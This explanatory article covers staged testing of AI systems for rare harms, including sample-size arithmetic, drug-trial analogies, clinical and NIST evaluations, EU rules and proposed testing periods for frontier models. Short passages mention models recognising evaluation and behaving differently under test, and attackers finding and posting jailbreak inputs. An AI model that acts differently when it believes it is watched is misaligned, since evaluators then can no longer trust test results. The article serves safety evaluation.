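# Staged field testing and pre-deployment evaluation of AI systems for rare harms

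## Why small tests miss rare harms

Developers usually test an AI system in stages before releasing it to everyone. They run it on prepared questions, ask people to try to make it misbehave, let a small group use it, and then widen the group. Medicine adopted this practice earlier, putting each drug through several rounds of trials before doctors may prescribe it, and makers of driverless cars also test in stages. The purpose is to find dangers while few people are exposed to them. Tests done before release are called pre-deployment evaluation.

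Small tests work well for faults that turn up often. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of fifty, a tester who reads three hundred conversations will almost certainly find an example. But ordinary tests are far too small to reveal harms that occur once in ten thousand conversations, or once in ten million. A popular system holds so many conversations that such harms can happen every day.

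Developers test AI models on far fewer queries than the models receive after release. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) report in *How People Use ChatGPT* that 700 million users were sending OpenAI's chatbot 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. A year later, OpenAI had more than a billion active users across its products, CTV News reported. Developers' test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, according to Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study from the AI company Anthropic. They point out that a model can answer every query safely in a small trial and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

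### Harm rates and clean results

The harm rate is the number of harmful events divided by the number of uses in which they could have occurred. The uses may be conversations, patients treated or miles driven, and their total is the exposure. A harm is rare if its rate is so low that a test of ordinary size will probably not show it. A test has a clean result if nobody observed a harmful event.

Suppose a harm has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each conversation, and conversations are independent. The chance that 10,000 conversations all pass without the harm is 0.999999^10,000, or about 0.99, so a test of that size has about a 1% chance of showing the harm. If the same system is then used for ten million conversations a day, the harm will occur ten times a day on average. The table repeats this calculation for other rates.

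| Harm rate per conversation | Chance that a test of 10,000 conversations shows the harm at least once | Expected harms per day at ten million conversations a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

If a system causes no harm in a test of 10,000 trials, that is good evidence against a harm rate of one in 1,000, since a system with that rate would pass only about once in 22,000 such tests. It is weak evidence against a rate of one in 10,000. It is almost no evidence against a rate of one in a million, because a system with that rate would pass 99 times in 100, nearly as often as a harmless one. The test size needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the harm.

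If anything, assuming that harms occur independently makes the test look more sensitive than it is. Real harms cluster, because one person may hold hundreds of similar conversations or one harmful request may spread among many users. At the same average rate, more clustering makes a sample more likely to contain no cases.

### One in a million of what?

A rate per message, a rate per conversation, a rate per user and a count per day are different numbers, even when they describe the same events. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) has a good illustration. In a given week, the company estimated, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and so did about 0.01% of messages. For signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of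 messages. (These are signs in what people wrote, and a sign of distress is no failure by the model, but rates of failure behave in the same way.)

Eighteen billion messages a week from 700 million users is about 26 messages per user. If the messages with signs of psychosis or mania had been spread randomly across users, 0.01% of messages would have come from about 0.26% of users, nearly four times OpenAI's estimate. The messages must therefore be concentrated among fewer people, with roughly 1.8 million a week coming from about 490,000 users. These results are reliable only to an order of magnitude, because the two sets of figures come from different months and OpenAI calls its estimates provisional. Still, the message rate alone is not enough to work out how many people were affected.

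A daily count has a different weakness: it depends on how much people use the system as well as how safe it is. The system in the worked example causes ten harms a day at ten million daily conversations and one a day at a million, though the system itself is unchanged. An individual's risk depends on how often that person uses it. Someone who has five conversations a day has 1,825 in a year, and so a chance of about one in 550 of encountering the harm that year.

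Published rates use different units. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and looked, among other things, for exchanges that could lead a user into distorted beliefs about reality. They found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports rates per 100,000 turns, where a turn is one reply by the model. To compare the two rates, a reader would need to know how many turns a conversation has and how the bad turns cluster within conversations.

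Evaluators need to count harms as carefully as they measure exposure. Sharma and colleagues could see conversations but seldom what users did afterwards, so they mostly counted the potential for harm. The grader, the person or model that decides whether an output is harmful, can also make mistakes. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 100 of a million conversations are harmful, a grader that recognises 99% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will flag 99 correctly and 9,999 by mistake. A grader that needs stronger evidence before flagging a conversation makes fewer such mistakes but misses more real harms, so a test may find no harm partly because the grader missed it.

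### Three reasons a test misses a harm

The simplest reason small tests miss rare harms is that they include too few trials. Jones and colleagues stress that even if test queries come from exactly the same mix as real ones, a much larger number of real queries will produce failures that the test did not. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse the same request many times and give a harmful answer once. A tester who tries each request only once therefore learns little about how the model may respond to it.

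Trials may also differ from real use, and a larger trial of the same kind does not fix this. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows long. Sharma and colleagues describe users who had Claude script their romantic messages word for word, over 50 to more than 100 exchanges in a conversation. Single-question tests would not show that pattern, however many were run. Use also changes over time. In conversations on which users had left feedback, Sharma and colleagues saw moderate or severe potential for harm become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not say why, and one possible explanation is a change in who leaves feedback.

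A test that differs from ordinary use can also exaggerate a harm. Red teamers deliberately search for inputs or situations that make a system fail, while field testers use the system for its ordinary purpose in real or nearly real conditions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran both kinds of test in a pilot (NIST, 2025). Red teamers tried to make a chatbot reveal the endings of television series, as a harmless stand-in for private or dangerous information, while field testers asked about series and hoped to avoid spoilers. The share of successful attacks does not measure how often ordinary users encounter the harm. OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5 model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and its automated graders found that the model behaved as intended 91% of the time. The company had picked these conversations because they were likely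 to cause failures, and it warns that the error rate does not represent average traffic.

Small tests also miss rare harms because the model or the user behaves differently under test. Williams and colleagues note that models sometimes infer that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, a problem known as evaluation awareness. People may do something similar. NIST's field testers were told to imagine that they wanted to plan a meal or a trip, and someone imagining a trip has less reason to press a chatbot, or to trust it, than someone about to buy a ticket. NIST evidently had this difference in mind, since it asked testers in a questionnaire how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip.

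### How rare is rare enough

Whether a harm rate is acceptable depends on how severe the harm is. NIST defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. If a meal planner ignores a user's dislike of mushrooms once in 10,000 conversations, the error is a nuisance, but ignoring a nut allergy at the same rate may kill someone.

Jones and colleagues observe that a single failure can be catastrophic for the gravest harms, so the question is whether one will happen at all. If a system handles ten million conversations a day, a developer who wants less than a 1% chance of any occurrence in a year needs a harm rate below about one in 360 billion conversations.

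Once a developer has set an acceptable harm rate, a test can go wrong in two ways. It can miss a harm, which means passing a system whose harm rate is too high, or raise a false alarm, which means stopping or rejecting a system whose rate is acceptable. Suppose the limit is one harm in 100,000 conversations, and the developer rejects any system that shows even one harm in testing. With a test of 10,000 conversations, a system at five times the limit still passes about 61% of the time. With 100,000 conversations, that system passes less than 1% of the time, but the rule also rejects about 39% of systems whose harm rate is half the limit.

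False alarms also harm people, though the harm is harder to see. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard professor who studies the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), discusses this with Sullivan and colleagues in *AI Testing and Evaluation*, a Microsoft Research podcast. He worries that a regulator who thinks only about what can go wrong will make drug development so slow or costly that some useful drugs arrive late or never.

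### The four phases of drug testing

Drug regulators have dealt with this trade-off for decades, and writers on AI testing often borrow their terms. The numbers below come from the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for patients.

- Phase I gives the drug to 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to learn how much of it the body tolerates and what its immediate side effects are.
- Phase II gives it to up to several hundred people who have the disease, to refine the dose, gather more safety data and look for early signs of an effect.
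- Phase III tests whether the drug helps, usually by comparing patients who receive it with patients who do not, in 300 to 3,000 people over one to four years.
- Phase IV follows several thousand patients after approval, when the drug is already on sale.

The FDA acknowledges that smaller, earlier studies may miss less common side effects. The arithmetic is the same as for chatbots. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 has about a 1% chance of appearing among 100 volunteers. Among 3,000 patients, the chance is about 26%, even if they all take the drug. If doctors then prescribe it to a million people, about a hundred will have the side effect.

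## The stages of testing and the conditions for moving between them

Unlike drug trials, which follow phases that regulators recognise, AI testing has no single sequence that all developers must follow, but most schemes run in a similar order. Developers first test the system offline, on prepared questions or past cases. They may then run it in silent mode, on live cases but with its output hidden from the people making decisions. Next, a few people use it under supervision. A trial then compares people who have the system with people who do not, and wide use follows. Between stages there is a gate, a decision point with conditions that the system must meet before exposure grows.

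In an invented example, a group of clinics wants a system that reads patients' messages and drafts replies. The harm they fear most is a reply that tells someone with an emergency to wait. The last column of the table gives the lowest harm rate at which each stage would have a 95% chance of turning up at least one harmful draft, assuming someone recognises every such draft. Reaching that chance takes about three times as many messages as the average gap between harms, so a harm that occurs once in 10,000 messages needs about 30,000.

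| Stage | Who is exposed | What testers measure | Messages | Lowest harm rate it would probably show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Nobody | Errors on past messages | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Silent mode | Nobody | Errors on live messages | 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Supervised use | Patients of ten nurses, who check every draft | Errors in drafts, and errors the nurses miss | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
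| Comparative trial | Patients at half the clinics | Patients' health, with and without the system | 30,000 with the system | 1 in 10,000 |
| Wide use | All patients | Incidents, complaints, samples of replies | 3 million in the first year | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The last column does not improve steadily because supervised use, where patients first face any risk, is also the smallest stage and so the worst at revealing rare harms.

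### Testing before anyone relies on the system

Offline tests endanger nobody, so testers can use as many cases as they can collect and grade. They can also choose cases in which the harm is possible. If one message in 100 concerns an emergency, the clinics can learn as much about this harm from 30,000 past emergency messages as from three million unselected ones.

Grading is often the harder part. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), an account of how Google evaluates health AI, reports that two physicians who rate the same material commonly differ by 30–40% or more. Google also uses models as graders, and the paper warns that experts need to check them because they have biases, such as a preference for long answers. The conditions for entering silent mode should therefore include a known error rate for the grader, a low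 error rate for the system, and a human baseline. *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) recommends measuring how well people do the same task, because an error rate means little without that comparison.

Silent mode tests the system on current patients and data, so it can reveal a broken data feed or a patient population unlike the one in the training data. *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials* (Anbil and Khot, 2026) gives the example of a system that predicted which emergency patients a hospital would admit, while the hospital hid the predictions from the staff who would have used them.

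But testers cannot learn from a hidden prediction what people would have done with it. In a conversation, the patient answers the reply that the nurse actually sent, so testers can judge the system's hidden draft of the next message but not the conversation that the draft would have started. They therefore miss harms that build up over fifty exchanges. The system should move to supervised use only if live results match the offline ones and the clinics have decided who will act on its output and who can overrule it.

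### Testing with people

In supervised use, nurses read each draft and correct it before sending. Testers learn much more from this stage if they count harmful drafts as well as the harm that reaches patients. Suppose nurses catch nine harmful drafts in ten. A harm that reaches one patient in 10,000 then starts as one harmful draft in 1,000, and testers will probably see at least one in 3,000 messages. If the clinics later stop checking drafts, the rate of harm to patients rises tenfold. It may rise sooner if nurses who have seen hundreds of good drafts read the next one less carefully. Park and colleagues list this sort of overreliance among the harms to look for. A larger trial should begin only after testers have measured both how often drafts were harmful and how often nurses missed the harm.

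A comparative trial tests whether the system improves patient outcomes. Park and colleagues argue that it should compare clinicians who have the system with clinicians who do not, because most such systems assist people rather than replace them. The trial can show an effect on common outcomes, but it is still too small to detect the rarest harms.

Suppose the trial finds no harms in 30,000 messages. At 95% confidence, the harm rate could still be as high as about one in 10,000. At that rate, three million messages in the first year would bring about 300 harms. In general, if a stage with *k* times the exposure follows one with no observed harms, the new stage could bring up to about 3*k* harms, however large the earlier stage was. A gate should therefore limit how fast use grows. If the clinics expand tenfold instead of a hundredfold, the new stage could bring up to about 30 harms, and they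 can check the results before expanding again.

Wide use should also require a way to notice harms, a way to switch the system off, and proof that the released version is the one tested in the trial. Harms will be hard to notice because nobody will read all three million replies, and checking a random 1% would cover 30,000, no more than in the trial. Complaints help, but Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues think complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough alone. Clinics can add signals that are easy to collect, such as the comments staff write when they override a recommendation, which Anbil and Khot mention as a source of feedback.

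### How medical frameworks divide the stages

In 2020, Park and colleagues, all IBM employees, adapted the phases of drug trials to clinical software. In their phase 0, developers study what users need, check the data and build the algorithm. Phase 1 corresponds to finding a drug's dose. Developers choose settings such as how readily the system raises an alert, weighing missed cases against false alarms. In phase 2, the intended users try the system in controlled conditions. Testers usually measure an intermediate outcome, such as whether decisions follow treatment guidelines, rather than patients' health. They use the result to justify a phase 3 trial and estimate how large it should be. Phase 4 consists of monitoring for deterioration after release.

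Anbil and Khot describe a four-phase version that Jacqueline You and four colleagues published in 2025. It includes tools that do not count as medical devices and gives silent mode a larger role. Google's scheme has three phases: developing the base model, developing the product, and monitoring after release. Silent trials, clinical pilots and staged rollouts come late in the product development phase.

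| Stage | Park and colleagues | Version described by Anbil and Khot | Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Phases 0 and 1 | Phase 1 | Base model and product development |
| Silent mode | Not a separate step | Phases 1 and 2 | Late product development |
| Supervised use | Phase 2 | Phase 2, for a few staff | Late product development |
| Comparative trial | Phase 3 | Phase 3 | Not a separate step |
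| Wide use | Phase 4 | Phase 4 | Monitoring after release |

The same phase number can mean different things in the two schemes. A system that has passed phase 2 in the 2020 scheme has been used by its intended users, while one that has passed phase 2 in the 2025 scheme may have spent most of that phase running in the background with its predictions hidden.

None of these frameworks sets a harm rate or a minimum exposure for moving from one stage to the next. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues reject universal cutoffs and want clinical and development teams to set numerical thresholds together, based on the risk of each application. This is reasonable, since a missed emergency and a clumsy sentence need different limits, but it also lets a company choose the standard its own product has to meet. Park and colleagues recognized this conflict of interest and advised that developers should ideally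 not evaluate their own tools, especially in the later phases.

Testing in phases is harder when a system keeps changing. Park and colleagues concede that software which learns in use may need several phases of re-evaluation at once. Google presents its three phases as a guide for choosing methods, with findings from monitoring used to inform the next version. Jacob Rosenthal, Ashley Beecy and Mert Sabuncu went further in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, arguing that the usual practice of training a model, freezing it and deploying it suits language models badly. They proposed "dynamic deployment", in which the trial covers the whole system, including its users and their routines, and continues while the system learns from feedback.

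This describes modern software more accurately, but it makes rare harms harder to rule out. Suppose a system handles 100,000 messages a month and its developer updates it every month. Monitoring any one version can reveal harms only as rare as about one in 33,000 messages, however many years the monitoring program runs. To rule out rarer harms, the developer has to combine data from several months, which requires showing that the updates didn't affect the harm in question. Even a small change to the wording of the system's instructions might affect it.

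### What NIST learned from testing at three levels

NIST's pilot, part of its ARIA programme, had three levels of testing: model testing, red teaming and field testing. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications. In model testing, NIST sent each application a list of fixed prompts. Each of the three scenarios (television spoilers, meal planning and trip planning) had between three and eight prompts.

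Seven annotators assessed a total of 508 dialogues. Fewer than 508 people held these dialogues, because NIST asked each field tester to work through all three scenarios, with a free session before each. NIST published example scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk.

| Application and scenario | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, trip planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
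| B, television spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each application had its worst score at a different level. Application A would have looked nearly faultless if tested only with fixed prompts, but fixed prompts gave application C its worst result. In these examples the overall score equals the highest, or worst, of the three, so a good result at one level cannot cancel a bad one at another. The same rule seems sensible for a gate between testing stages.

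NIST warns against comparing the applications' scores with each other, because their tasks differ. Scores from different levels of testing are not quite comparable either, because the field and red-team scores include the testers' own opinions and the model-testing score does not. Application B's field score, for example, is the average of 3.58 from annotators and 5.00 from users. On annotators' judgments alone, B scored slightly worse in red teaming (3.75) than in field testing (3.58).

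The pilot was far too small to test for rare harms, though this is no criticism of a pilot. It averaged about 73 dialogues per application. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 ordinary dialogues would have a 0.7% chance of appearing in that many, and many of the pilot's dialogues were attacks or fixed prompts. The pilot did find common problems. After calibration, the annotators judged that an application had broken its rules, which includes withholding information it should have given, in 49 of 267 decisions. Before calibration, they had been unable to decide in 111 of 964 judgments. That much uncertainty would be unacceptable in a programme looking for one harm in 10,000, because the unclear cases would outnumber the real ones many times over.

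NIST envisioned the full programme as larger, with perhaps several thousand field testers in repeated sessions. If 3,000 people each held five sessions with the same application, the chance of seeing a harm that occurs in one in 10,000 sessions would be about 78%. For a harm that occurs in one in a million, it would be 1.5%.

### Legal conditions for field tests in Europe

Unlike NIST's voluntary pilot, the European Union's AI Act sets legal conditions for some field tests. Article 60 of the 2024 text covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, for instance in hiring, education, credit or policing.

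A developer who wants to test such a system in real-world conditions outside a regulator's supervised "sandbox" must write a testing plan and get approval from the national authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law forbids approval by silence. The test may last six months, and the developer can extend it by up to six more by notifying the authority and explaining why. Participants must give informed consent and may leave at any time without explanation. Consent is not required in law enforcement when asking for it would prevent the test. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. After a serious incident, such as a death, the developer must report it and take immediate measures to reduce the danger. If that fails, the developer must suspend the test until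 the measures are in place, or end it.

These conditions protect the people in the test, as clinical trial rules do, but they do not set how much the test must find out. Article 60 specifies no minimum exposure or acceptable harm rate, and its time limit restricts how much evidence a test can collect. A system with 1,000 uses a day would collect about 183,000 in six months, enough to reveal a harm that occurs in roughly one in 60,000 uses. The duty to keep decisions reversible is right, but it means the test measures the system under supervision, which may be safer than the system alone.

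The testing rules were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that an amending regulation has moved the compliance deadline for most of these high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. *AI Act*, an implementation timeline from the European Parliament's research service, gives 2028 as the year of full effect. The delay removes, for now, one legal reason to gather good evidence from a field test before selling. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the whole Act as a space for continual experiment and regulatory learning, which it says makes the regulatory environment less stable.

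### Approval and waiting periods for frontier models

Article 60 applies to particular uses, so it fits general-purpose models poorly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, outlines a law that would apply to the most capable of these models, known as frontier models, whatever their use. The law would include risk assessments, mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations that they license, and a government power to block a release, or even training and internal use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.

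A drug stays off the market until a regulator approves it, but under a power to block, an AI model is released unless the government finds a reason to stop it. Missing evidence therefore counts against a drug but favours a model's release. This matters a great deal for rare harms, because a test that finds no harm is weak evidence of safety. The forecaster Eli Lifland supports the power to block in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), but sees no way to avoid contested judgment calls given the current science of risk assessment.

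A gate before public release may also come too late. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, argues that internal use can already pose unacceptable risks and that even storing a powerful model creates a danger of theft. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing only the final version could not have caught recent incidents that arose earlier in development. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model exposed failures that the company's tests had missed.

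Outside testers get very little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that the UK AI Security Institute had eight days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. When testing has to end by a launch date, a company under pressure can cut back the testing instead of delaying the launch.

One option is to fix the length of testing in advance. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a personal post on the forum LessWrong from November 2026, proposes a legal minimum period of safety testing before a company may use a new model internally. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. For a set number of calendar days after that, staff could use this version only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to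 90, because more capable models may have problems that take longer to appear, such as those involving memory, very long tasks or many copies working together.

The rule would apply to model families substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. Training could continue during the wait. Annawang considered blocking training too, but thought developers would then submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

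A guaranteed testing period keeps the launch date from cutting tests short, but it doesn't ensure that testers run enough conversations to find rare harms. Testers who run 100,000 conversations a day for ten days can expect to see harms that occur as rarely as about once in 330,000 conversations. If they run only 500 prompts in those ten days, they learn no more than they would have by running them in an afternoon. The length of the period matters in itself only for harms that take time to develop. For example, a ten-day test will not reveal a failure that appears in the third week of a task, however many copies the testers run.

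Amodei's law would also include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, meant to slow AI development. During that period, developers could not use a new frontier model for research that improves later models, but they could use it for other internal work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, which the mathematician Olle Häggström calls inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use a forecasting model to estimate that 14 days would delay superintelligence by 37 days. It remains unclear how much safety testing would happen during the wait. Amodei's proposal calls for mandatory testing separately, and it would be natural to combine the two requirements.

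### How far the comparison with drugs holds

The case for borrowing from medicine is strong where it depends on arithmetic, which is the same for a drug and a chatbot. Other parts of the comparison are weaker.

Software changes after approval, whereas a tablet on sale has the same composition as the one in the trial. The people who use the software also change, so an old test result can become unreliable even if the product stays the same. Park and colleagues draw a parallel with antibiotics, which lose their effect as bacteria become resistant.

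Attackers are a more serious difficulty. Most side effects in patients occur without anyone trying to cause them, at a rate that stays fairly steady from trial to clinic. With an AI system, someone can search for the one input in ten million that produces a dangerous answer and post it online, so a failure that was rare in ordinary use may be common by the next morning. Even if ordinary users encounter no failures during testing, that result doesn't put an upper limit on how common such a failure could become.

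Regulators also approve a drug for particular conditions, whereas one language model may draft letters, explain test results and talk to someone in distress. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues point out that traditional evaluation works well for a single task but badly for thousands. They therefore choose the most important "user journeys" to test, each defined by a particular kind of user, a goal and a series of steps towards it. This selection leaves many uses untested, but it is unavoidable. If 30,000 conversations with no observed harm were spread evenly over 1,000 uses, each use would get only 30, and its harm rate could still be as high as about one in ten.

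Evaluation awareness is another problem, because a model, unlike a drug, may behave differently when it knows it is being tested. For this reason, Joey KL proposes gradual release as an additional safeguard in a short LessWrong post, since even a very capable model will struggle to tell real use during a limited release from real use after a full one. This is a good argument for having a field stage, though the people in that stage are then exposed to any risk the laboratory tests failed to measure.

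In other respects AI testers are better off than doctors. They can cheaply return a model to the same starting condition and give it the same input 10,000 times, which a doctor cannot do with a patient and a dose. They can also repeat every offline test after each update. Comparative trials with people cost more, but developers can run many of them in the time one drug trial takes.

A company can withdraw a hosted AI system within minutes, whereas a drug remains in patients' bodies and homes. This justifies moving a hosted system to the next stage on weaker evidence in some cases, provided that the possible harm is mild and reversible. It does not justify doing so for models whose weights anyone can download, because the company cannot recall the copies. Even with a hosted system, the company has to detect harm before it can respond. If a service causes ten harms a day and the company takes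 two weeks to notice, about 140 harms will have occurred before anyone turns the system off.

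## How many trials a rare harm requires

The clinics' tests had to be about three times as long as the average gap between harms, and that factor of three comes from a short calculation. Let p be the harm rate and n the number of independent trials. Each trial passes without harm with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate at which a clean result would still happen one time in twenty, set that probability to 5% and solve for p:

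(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. If the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than one in twenty tests of n trials would produce no harm, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the rate. A bound of one in 100,000 requires about 300,000 trials without harm, and a bound of one in ten million requires about 30 million.

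James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in a 1983 journal article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever a paper reports a complication rate of zero, or when they have not yet had a disaster with a procedure themselves. It recommends the rule for more than 30 patients. At 30 patients, the rule gives a bound of 10%, compared with the exact value of 9.5%.

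The same formula applies to sets of test prompts. AdvBench, for example, is a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that if a model answers all of them safely, the upper bound on its harm rate for such requests is 0.57%, or one in 174. Kaur argues that a developer concerned about a harm rate near one in 10,000 should publish that bound instead of announcing that it observed no harmful outputs.

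### When a test finds one or two harms

If the test shows some harms, the tester needs the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound. After k harms in n trials, it is the rate p at which k or fewer harms would have a 5% chance:

Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to k

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. When k = 0, only one term remains, and the equation becomes the one used to derive the rule of three.

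| Harms observed | 95% upper bound | Trials for a bound of 1 in 10,000 | Trials for a bound of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 47,400 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 63,000 | 630,000 |

These bounds are one-sided, with the whole 5% chance of error at the top. Statistical software often prints a two-sided 95% interval, which allows 2.5% at each end. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that after zero events the rate cannot lie below the interval, so the interval has 97.5% confidence. Its upper limit is about 3.7/n, and lowering that limit to one in 100,000 takes 369,000 trials without an event instead of 300,000. Two laboratories can therefore report different "95%" bounds from identical results.

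A rule that allows no harms needs the fewest trials, but it rejects many good systems. With 300,000 trials and no harms allowed, a system has a 90% chance of passing only if its true rate is below about one in 2.8 million, 28 times lower than the limit the test is meant to enforce. With 474,000 trials and one harm allowed, a rate of one in 890,000 gives the same chance. Testers have to choose the number of trials and allowed harms before they start. If they add the extra 174,000 trials only after seeing a harm, a system at the limit has about an 8% chance of passing, instead of 5%.

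*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also points out that upper bounds become too pessimistic when testers multiply them. Suppose the clinics in the earlier example find no harmful drafts among 3,000, and the nurses catch all 300 harmful drafts that testers have planted. The rule of three gives upper bounds of one harmful draft in 1,000 and one miss by the nurses in 100. Multiplying the two gives a bound of one in 100,000 for harmful replies that reach patients. But if both rates were that high, both tests would have come out clean only 0.25% of the time. A joint calculation at 95% confidence gives a bound of about one in 400,000.

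Testers can learn this much from 3,300 trials, which is a good reason to measure each step that leads to a harm separately. The result depends on the nurses treating planted drafts as they treat real ones, and on testers being able to invent mistakes as hard to spot as the ones the system makes.

### Why comparisons cost more

Developers often want to know whether a new version is safer than the old one, which takes many more trials than putting a bound on one version's harm rate. The usual formula for the number of trials in each group is:

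n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two harm rates. The value 1.96 sets a two-sided error rate of 5%, so two equally safe versions would appear to differ in one test out of twenty. The value 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a difference of the stated size if it exists.

To detect a fall from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000, the developer needs about 471,000 trials per group, or 942,000 in all. The old version would then cause about 47 harms and the new one about 24. The gap between the two counts would typically vary from test to test by about 8, which is roughly the square root of their sum. The expected gap of 24 is 2.8 times that, and 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula.

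Smaller improvements take far more data to detect. Detecting a 10% reduction from a rate of one in 10,000 would require about 15 million trials per group. A doubling is easier to detect than a halving because a worse system produces more harms to count. Detecting a rise from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000 takes about 235,000 trials per group.

Giving both versions the same prompts can help. If the new version fails only on prompts where the old one also failed, about 160,000 prompts are enough to detect the halving. If the two versions fail on entirely different prompts, pairing saves nothing. (Showing that a new version is no worse than the old one by more than an agreed amount is a different problem, with its own sample sizes.)

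Current test sets are too small for such comparisons even when harms are fairly common. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% takes 4,670 prompts per group, and that a test with AdvBench's 520 prompts would detect it only 23% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), developers who call a model "safer than its predecessor" mean that it scored better on a set of evaluations that someone built. For rare harms, a better score can easily be luck. If two versions both have a harm rate of one in 10,000 and each is tested 10,000 times, the new one will show fewer harms than the old one about 35% of the time.

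### Using evidence from earlier tests

The rule of three ignores anything known about the harm rate before the test, and it doesn't give the probability that the rate is below the bound. Bayesian analysis does give that probability, but it requires a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each harm rate was before the test. Updating the prior with the test results gives a posterior distribution. A convenient prior for harm rates is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. After k harms in n trials, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters a + k and b + n − k, so a works much like a count of earlier harms and b like a count of earlier harmless trials.

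With a = b = 1, which makes every harm rate equally plausible at the start, the 95% bound after a clean result is almost exactly the rule of three. Another common prior for expressing ignorance, a = b = 0.5, gives about 1.9/n, so a tester using it would need only 192,000 clean trials for a bound of one in 100,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* notes that such "noninformative" priors can give conflicting advice, and argues for a prior that includes all available information.

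It also argues that using upper bounds out of caution can lead to worse decisions later. Suppose an old system is known to cause two harms per 100,000 uses, and its replacement causes none in 100,000 trials. The upper bound for the replacement is three per 100,000, so a developer who compares that bound with the old system's rate will keep the old system. But if all rates were considered equally plausible before the trials, the replacement's expected rate is about one per 100,000, so keeping the old system would probably cause more harm.

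Earlier evidence can greatly reduce the number of new trials needed. If the previous version went through 200,000 trials without a harm, and the developer counts them all, the new version needs only 100,000 clean trials to reach a bound of one in 100,000. A developer who is less sure that the versions are similar could count each old trial as half a trial, and would then need 200,000 new ones. *Don’t Pass@𝑘*, which proposes a Bayesian framework for evaluating language models, allows testers to use prior evidence "when appropriate", but it is hard to decide when that is.

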